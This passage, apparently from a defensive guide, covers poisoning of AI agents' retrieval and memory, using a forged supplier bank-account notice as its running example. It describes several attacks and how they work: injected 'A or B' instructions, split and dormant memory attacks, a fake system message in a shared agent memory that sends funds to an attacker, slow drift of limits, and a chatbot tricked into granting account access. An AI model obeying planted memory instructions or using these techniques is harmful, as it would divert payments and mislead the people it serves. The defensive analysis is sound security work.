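ReliabilityRAG outperforms RobustRAG most on long answers. With Mistral-7B, it increased the time per question from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds, mainly because the model must first read each document separately.

Shen and colleagues prove that the method's chance of keeping a hostile document shrinks rapidly as the number of documents grows, if at most a fifth of them are hostile. The proof also requires a low false-alarm rate, which is how often the comparing model reports a contradiction between two honest answers. With h honest documents, that rate must be below 1/(2h), which is about 6% for eight honest documents and 0.5% for a hundred. A longer list doesn't make the comparing model more accurate, so this condition is hard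 to meet for long lists, where the guarantee is strongest. In simulations with a false-alarm rate of 5%, hostile documents rarely got through until they made up about 3 of 10 or 7 of 20.

The proof also assumes that the comparing model's errors are independent, but an attacker can try to cause the same error many times. Shen and colleagues planted an instruction to answer "A or B", where A was correct. The comparing model rarely detected a contradiction between "A or B" and A. In a version of the system for 50 documents, the hostile document got through on 72% of questions when it ranked first, compared with 61% for the ordinary attack. Accuracy didn't fall, because the model usually chose A when it read the documents together. An attacker could also write a document that looks harmless when the model reads it alone and gives its instruction only when other documents are present. The proof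 doesn't cover this attack.

### Other defences from 2025 and 2026

AstuteRAG and TrustRAG, both from 2025, recognise false passages partly by using what the language model learned in training. In Shen and colleagues' tests with a small Llama model, one hostile instruction in the top document cut AstuteRAG's accuracy on the news questions from 66% to 3%. Neither method seems suited to the purchasing agent, since no model has learned a small supplier's account number.

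*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids the separate readings. It forms every group of n passages from the K retrieved, and picks the group whose combined embedding lies closest to more than half of the others. This works only if most groups contain no planted passage. Ten passages in groups of three give 120 groups. If one passage is planted, 84 groups are clean, but if two are planted, only 56 are, which is fewer than half.

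Tan and colleagues report 71% accuracy and a 1% attack success rate on one collection when 20% of the retrieved passages were poisoned. Their theorem limits how far planted passages can move the combined embedding, but it doesn't guarantee a correct answer. This matters for bank details because two notes that differ only in the account number probably have nearly the same embedding.

### When the vote fails

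The margin rule requires an estimate of m, the number of votes the attacker controls, and one person can control many. In *PoisonedRAG*, planted texts made up an average of 4.8 of the five retrieved results, so a vote among those results would almost unanimously favor the attacker. The operator can limit each contributor to one vote, but this helps only if the attacker can't easily open more accounts.

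Ranking is an unreliable way to break ties in such a collection. Shen and colleagues assume that it is hard for hostile pages to reach the top of a web search, because search engines have fought manipulation for decades. Their 50-document system kept a hostile document on 61% of questions when that document ranked first and on 0.8% when it ranked last. But in an embedding search, an attacker can make a document rank first by repeating the question in it. For company documents, Shen and colleagues suggest using signals such as the author's seniority or the date of the last update instead, but the date would favour the fraudster's newer notice.

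Voting also fails when few sources contain the answer. In Shen and colleagues' tests, only 19% to 31% of the retrieved documents contained it, or two to three out of ten. An answer needs a lead of at least 3 to be safe against one hostile vote, so an answer found in only one record can't be safe. RobustRAG lowers its keyword threshold when most passages contain no answer, which lets a single correct answer survive, but a planted answer would survive the same way.

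Voting also favours old information. Suppose the agent reads each record separately and finds one notice that the supplier has changed banks and four older records with the previous account. The notice gets only one vote, however many confirmations it cites, so the older records outvote it. This protects the agent if the notice is false, but if it is genuine, the agent keeps paying a closed account. Older records don't contradict a change of bank, so the agent shouldn't count them as votes against it. It needs to check the change with a source that has current information, for example by having an employee call the supplier on the number in the original contract.

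The agent shouldn't decide by majority vote for some records. The employee's payment hold may be the only record of the dispute, and nine records that don't mention the hold aren't evidence against it. A false hold delays a payment until someone checks it, but if the agent ignores a genuine hold, the payment goes out. One credible record should therefore be enough to stop a payment, though the agent would need more than one to change the account.

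## Limiting, detecting and undoing the harm of a bad record

A false account number can pass every check described so far, for example if it comes from the bearing supplier's hijacked mailbox. The operator therefore has to plan for some bad records getting through. It can keep them from spreading, block the most damaging actions, and prepare to find and remove bad records later.

### Separate memories for users and agents

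A false record misleads only the agents that read it. A blog post from Princeton University describes an attack on Eliza, an agent that can send money and uses one memory across platforms such as Discord and Twitter. An attacker plants a fake system message in the memory. When another user later makes a normal request, the agent follows the fake message and sends funds to the attacker's wallet. If each user had a separate memory, the agent wouldn't have found the message when it served the second user.

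Agents with different jobs can have separate memories too. The purchasing company could let one agent read the mail and another prepare payments. The mail agent would write to its own store, and the payment agent would see a new account number only after somebody had confirmed it. Payment holds could pass between the stores automatically, since a false hold only causes a delay. Separate memories don't help if one agent both reads the supplier's email and pays the supplier.

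### Scoring new records

The operator can also screen each record before storing it. Faizan, in *Beyond Prompt Injection*, a proposal from the security company Forcepoint, adds up risk points for each new record:

- 30 points if the text tries to influence later sessions, with phrases such as "from now on";
- 30 points if it names a domain, contact or vendor that the organisation hasn't dealt with before;
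- 40 points if it contradicts a stored record;
- 20 points if it changes a sensitive category, such as banking details.

The reputation of the source also counts. The software can reject a record with a high score, quarantine it or ask the user to confirm it.

A notice of the bearing supplier's new account would get 60 points, for a contradiction and a sensitive category, whether it was forged or genuine. The score can't be used to distinguish the two, but it does flag a change that somebody should check. Faizan's sample program uses different rules and would give a note such as "Bearing supplier: account ends in 8820 since March" only 25 points, below its threshold of 50. Faizan calls the program a proof of concept and reports no measurements.

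Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, did test their filter, AM-Sentry. In its medium setting, a language model rates each record and a formula makes the decision:

usefulness = 0.6 × utility + 0.4 × trust

vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

The filter stores a record if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its vulnerability is below 0.6. The type score is 1 for an instruction, 0.1 for contact information and 0 for a fact. The origin score is 1 for a user's statement, 0.5 for a client's email and 0.2 for an untrusted email. An instruction from an untrusted email has a vulnerability of 1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8, so the filter rejects it. If the model classifies an account number as contact information or a fact, its vulnerability can't exceed 0.1, whoever sent it.

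The formula also treats text as trusted if it appears to come from the user. Microsoft (2026) observed companies using links that open an AI assistant with a pre-filled prompt, including instructions about what to remember. When the user clicks the link, the company's text arrives as the user's own message. An operator should label such text as external or disable pre-filled prompts.

In AM-Sentry's strictest setting, one model rates seven properties of a record, including whether it could change the agent's behaviour, and a second model looks for signs that the record manipulated the first. An optional screen also checks records when the agent retrieves them.

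Torres and colleagues tested the filter with 16 attacks by email and calendar invitation, one of which falsely announced a colleague's new email address. Without a filter, five agents stored the hostile text about 98% of the time. The strictest setting reduced this to 15% with three of the four language models, but only to 77% with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. Adding the retrieval screen reduced the rate of successful attacks to below 12% for the other models and to 20% for Llama.

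The wording of an attack strongly affected whether prompt injection detectors caught it. When asked to look for injected instructions, GPT-5.4-mini found 85% of the attacks that gave orders but only 6% of those that stated false facts or made polite requests. DataFilter, a model trained for this task, found none of either kind. AM-Sentry did better on the polite attacks, but the attackers in the test didn't know about the filter and couldn't adapt to it.

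### Attacks that look harmless one record at a time

A filter that judges each record separately can miss harm that occurs only when the agent combines several. Gao, Xia and colleagues (July 2026) tested this on ten language models with a benchmark of 1,227 cases called *MemPoison*, which is separate from Wang and colleagues' attack of the same name.

The researchers compared three kinds of attack. A direct attack plants one openly false record. A split attack spreads the falsehood over several records, such as "The bearing supplier uses two banks", "It wants invoices after March paid through the second" and "The second account ends in 8820". A dormant attack, such as an instruction to send a copy of the month-end financial report to an outside address, has no effect until a certain situation occurs.

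The table shows how often each attack succeeded, and how often the agents answered correctly when there was no attack.

| Defence | Direct | Split | Dormant | Correct without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% | 94% |
| Preferring reliable sources during retrieval | 44% | 17% | 72% | 94% |
| Consistency check before writing | 5% | 23% | 28% | 94% |
| Language model judges each record before writing | 12% | 22% | 19% | 94% |
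| Combination of retrieval, writing and anomaly checks | 4% | 12% | 14% | 94% |
| Standard perplexity filter | 50% | 45% | 69% | 61% |

The consistency check nearly eliminates direct attacks but lets through about a quarter of the others. Preferring reliable sources has almost no effect on direct attacks but cuts split attacks by two thirds, probably because a split attack fails if any part is missing. When an agent retrieved all the parts together, they caused the false answer in 83.6% of cases, even with filters in place.

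Attacks succeeded more often when the record came from a tool or another agent than when it came from the user's messages, which is another reason to keep the mail agent's notes away from the payment agent.

### Useful memories lost to filtering

The perplexity filter lowered correct answers from 94% to 61% and stopped hardly any attacks. The other defences seem to lower accuracy very little by comparison, but the 94% comes from tests in which nobody wrote a hostile record, and it doesn't measure how often a filter would reject a genuine change of bank.

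Torres and colleagues test usefulness in a setting closer to real work, with deadlines and contact details that change during a simulated week. With the memory system A-MEM, the retrieval screen or the strictest setting lowered some models' F1 scores by 0.01 to 0.04 (on a scale from 0 to 1). Llama also lost useful memories because it indiscriminately blocked genuine records.

*Understanding Stage-Wise Utility-Risk Trade-offs in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) measured usefulness and risk separately for writing, managing and retrieving memories, using 11 models. At the writing stage, making admission stricter or looser had nonlinear effects, so an operator can't assume that a slightly stricter filter will have a slightly larger effect. At the retrieval stage, usefulness and risk rose and fell together.

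Quarantining a record instead of rejecting it avoids some of this loss. If the system rejects a notice that an account has closed, the notice is lost and the company may keep paying that account. Quarantine keeps the notice for an employee to review and prevents the agent from using it for payments in the meantime.

### Confirming dangerous changes through another channel

The last chance to stop a false record from causing harm is just before the agent acts on it. The operator can limit what the agent can do, for example by letting it prepare payments but not release them or edit the list of approved accounts. The bank's or the accounting system's permissions have to enforce these limits, because the model may not follow a rule that appears only in its instructions.

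Suppose the forged notice has passed every earlier check, and the agent prepares a payment of €50,000 to the account ending in 8820. The payment then goes through these steps:

1. The payment software compares the account with a list of confirmed accounts that the agent can't change.
2. It finds only the account ending in 4471, so it holds the payment.
3. An employee calls the supplier on the number in the original contract and asks whether the account has changed.
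4. The supplier says no. The employee rejects the payment and reports the note.

This works because the confirmation doesn't depend on the agent's memory or the supplier's mailbox. It would fail if the employee called a number from the notice, or got a number from the agent that the fraudster had planted too. It would also fail if someone at the supplier was part of the fraud.

The calls take little time if the company makes them only when a supplier's bank details change. If 2% of 5,000 suppliers change banks each year, the company has to make 100 calls a year, or about two a week.

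Passwords, access rights and security settings need the same protection. Torres and colleagues mention hackers who took over Instagram accounts by tricking Meta's AI support chatbot into granting access. If an agent's memory contains a new recovery address for an account, the agent shouldn't be able to use it until the owner confirms it through an existing login or a known phone number.

There is some evidence that an agent can also benefit from checking a trusted source itself. In a Stanford student project, *An RL Framework for Persistent Memory Attacks on LLM Agents*, Arora and Menon trained an attacker that was good at getting false memories stored and retrieved. The agent often saw the false value but still answered with the true one from a trusted tool. The operator shouldn't rely on this behaviour to protect payments, since the model can still answer with the false value.

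### Noticing a bad record already in use

To detect a planted preference for one brand of bearings, which confirming accounts doesn't reveal, the company can regularly ask the agent questions with known answers. For example, it can ask which bearing suppliers meet a certain specification and compare the reply with a list an employee has approved. A different answer is a reason to check the records behind it, though it isn't proof of an attack. The company should run this test on a copy of the memory to avoid creating new records in the original.

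The company can also plant harmless test records, such as an invented supplier with a unique account number. If that number appears in an answer to another user, the separation between users has failed. If the number appears in a summary after the company deletes the record, deletion doesn't reach derived records. To test the whole path of an attack, the company can email its own agent a false notice from an outside address and follow what happens over the next few weeks.

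Such a test has to last long enough to catch delayed effects. A researcher at the University of Regina and Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary examined 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks, covering chain poisoning, rewritten policies, hidden triggers and slow drift. Attacks with hidden triggers or slow drift could pass checks of individual steps, and their effects appeared only in later interactions. Some attacks looked more suspicious at one stage, then less suspicious, and still succeeded. The researcher's article, which Stuff republished from The Conversation, gives no success rates, so it supports testing over longer periods but doesn't show how much such tests improve detection.

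Slow drift is easy to miss because every change is small. Suppose the agent remembers the highest price it may accept for a bearing, and a seller's messages raise that limit by 2% at a time. After 20 changes, the limit is 49% higher (1.02²⁰ = 1.49). The check should therefore compare each new limit with the last one a person approved, not with the previous value. A record with a hidden trigger has no effect until the trigger's condition occurs, so the company would have to test for it by simulating important situations such as the month-end payment run.

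The operator also needs a log of which records the agent retrieved before each action, with the exact text it received, because the memory may have changed by the time someone investigates. *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection* (Leong, 2026) uses the order of logged steps to detect attacks. In the system Leong studied, an attack that sends data out by email had to look up a fact in memory first, which other sessions rarely did. This pattern wouldn't help with payments, since the purchasing agent looks up an account before every legitimate payment. There, the log is more useful for tracing an error that somebody has already discovered.

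### Finding the record and its copies

After discovering a false payment, the company should first stop automatic payments and new writes to the memory, and save a copy of the memory as evidence. It can then check the log to see which records the agent had retrieved.

The one that looks most suspicious may not be responsible. In an airline-booking example in *DriftGuard* (2026), a conspicuous record was a decoy, while an ordinary-looking one redirected the payment. A more reliable test is to repeat the agent's run without each record in turn, with the payment tool disconnected. Gao and colleagues define a record's influence as

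Δᵢ = d(r, r₋ᵢ)

where r is the original response, r₋ᵢ is the response without record i, and d measures how much they differ. For ten retrieved records, this takes ten repeat runs.

Testing one record at a time can mislead if several records work together, so the researchers also remove them in pairs and calculate

Ωᵢⱼ = Δᵢ + Δⱼ − d(r, r₋ᵢⱼ)

Here, d is 1 if removing the records stops the false payment and 0 if it doesn't. If a split attack needs two records together, removing either one stops the payment, so Ω is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If two notes each contain the complete false account, only removing both stops the payment, so Ω is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. Testing every pair among ten records takes 45 more runs.

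In the benchmark, removing the planted records turned 89% to 96% of the false answers back into correct ones, depending on the kind of attack. But Gao and colleagues already knew which records they had planted, and an investigator would have to find them first.

The investigator must then look for records derived from the false one. Yang and colleagues found that hostile content spread within all five memory systems they tested. If the service has kept derivation histories, the company can use them to trace every note and summary that came from the forged email. Otherwise, it has to search for the account number and for similar text, and may miss a summary such as "The supplier's new bank works well." The company also has to remove or mark the original email, or the agent could read it again and write the same note.

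### Removing records or restoring a snapshot

If the company finds all the bad records, it can delete them and restore the genuine ones they replaced. If it isn't sure it has found them all, it can return the whole memory to a snapshot from before the attack, but this also undoes legitimate changes made since the snapshot.

Suppose the latest clean snapshot is from 1 March. On 10 March, the company deleted a sole trader's bank details at the trader's request. On 15 March, an employee recorded a payment hold. On 20 March, the agent saved the forged account. Restoring the snapshot would remove the forged account, but it would also bring back the deleted bank details and lose the payment hold.

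To prevent this, the company should keep a list of deletions outside the memory, with record labels but not the deleted text, and use it to repeat the deletions in the restored copy before any agent can use that copy. If the company encrypted the sole trader's records under a separate key and destroyed every copy of that key, the records remain unreadable after a restore. The company should also review genuine records written since the snapshot and add them back, starting with payment holds and withdrawn permissions.

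Kiteworks' *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* describes a tool that can allow, redact, quarantine or block new content and, after detecting an attack, return the memory to a "known-good" state. But if a false record goes unnoticed for six weeks, someone still has to work out which earlier state was good.

Without a version history, the company can't see when the false account first appeared, what it replaced or which summaries changed afterwards. A service that replaces contradicted entries may have erased the genuine account. The company would then have to rebuild the memory from its own emails and contracts, if it kept them. Even a version history may not go back far enough. Anthropic's 30-day history wouldn't cover the six weeks between the forged brochure and the invoice in the earlier example.

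Removing a bad record from memory doesn't undo what the agent has already done. The company should use the log to list every action that followed the record's retrieval, starting with payments, access changes and messages to outsiders. It may need to ask its bank to recall a payment, correct advice the agent gave to employees, and warn the operators of other agents that received the record.

### One published procedure

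AWS's guidance on memory isolation and integrity controls, discussed earlier, partly addresses the harm of a bad record through separate memories, keyed hashes on sensitive records, and AgentCore's retention of outdated records.

Experiments support these measures to different degrees. The MINJA attack indirectly supports separation because it relies on shared memory. Torres and colleagues' experiment assumed that nobody could tamper with the memory directly, yet the agents still stored nearly all the hostile texts. This confirms that keyed hashes don't stop poisoning. Keeping outdated records should make recovery easier, but none of the experiments above measured by how much.

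### What to put in the contract

An operator can set up filters and payment rules itself, but it needs the provider's help to investigate and repair a hosted memory. The contract should therefore cover at least the following.

| Term | What the provider should agree to |
|---|---|
| History | Keep every version of a record, with its time, its author and the messages it came from, for longer than a false record is likely to go unnoticed. Exclude data that the operator has asked to erase. |
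| Export | Deliver all records, versions and source links in a documented format, including after the contract ends. |
| Incident notice | Report break-ins, lost data and faults in the separation of accounts within a fixed time, and name the affected records and searches. |
| Audit | Give the operator access to read, write and deletion logs, allow staged attacks on its own account, and let an independent auditor inspect the controls. |

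The operator should also ask the provider for notice before it changes the model that extracts or merges memories, because earlier test results may no longer apply. For a payment agent, 30 days of history is probably too short, and a year would cover suppliers who invoice only once a year.

The company should test these terms before it needs them. It could plant a false account for an invented supplier, let the service create summaries from it, and try to remove every trace using only the history and export the provider supplies.
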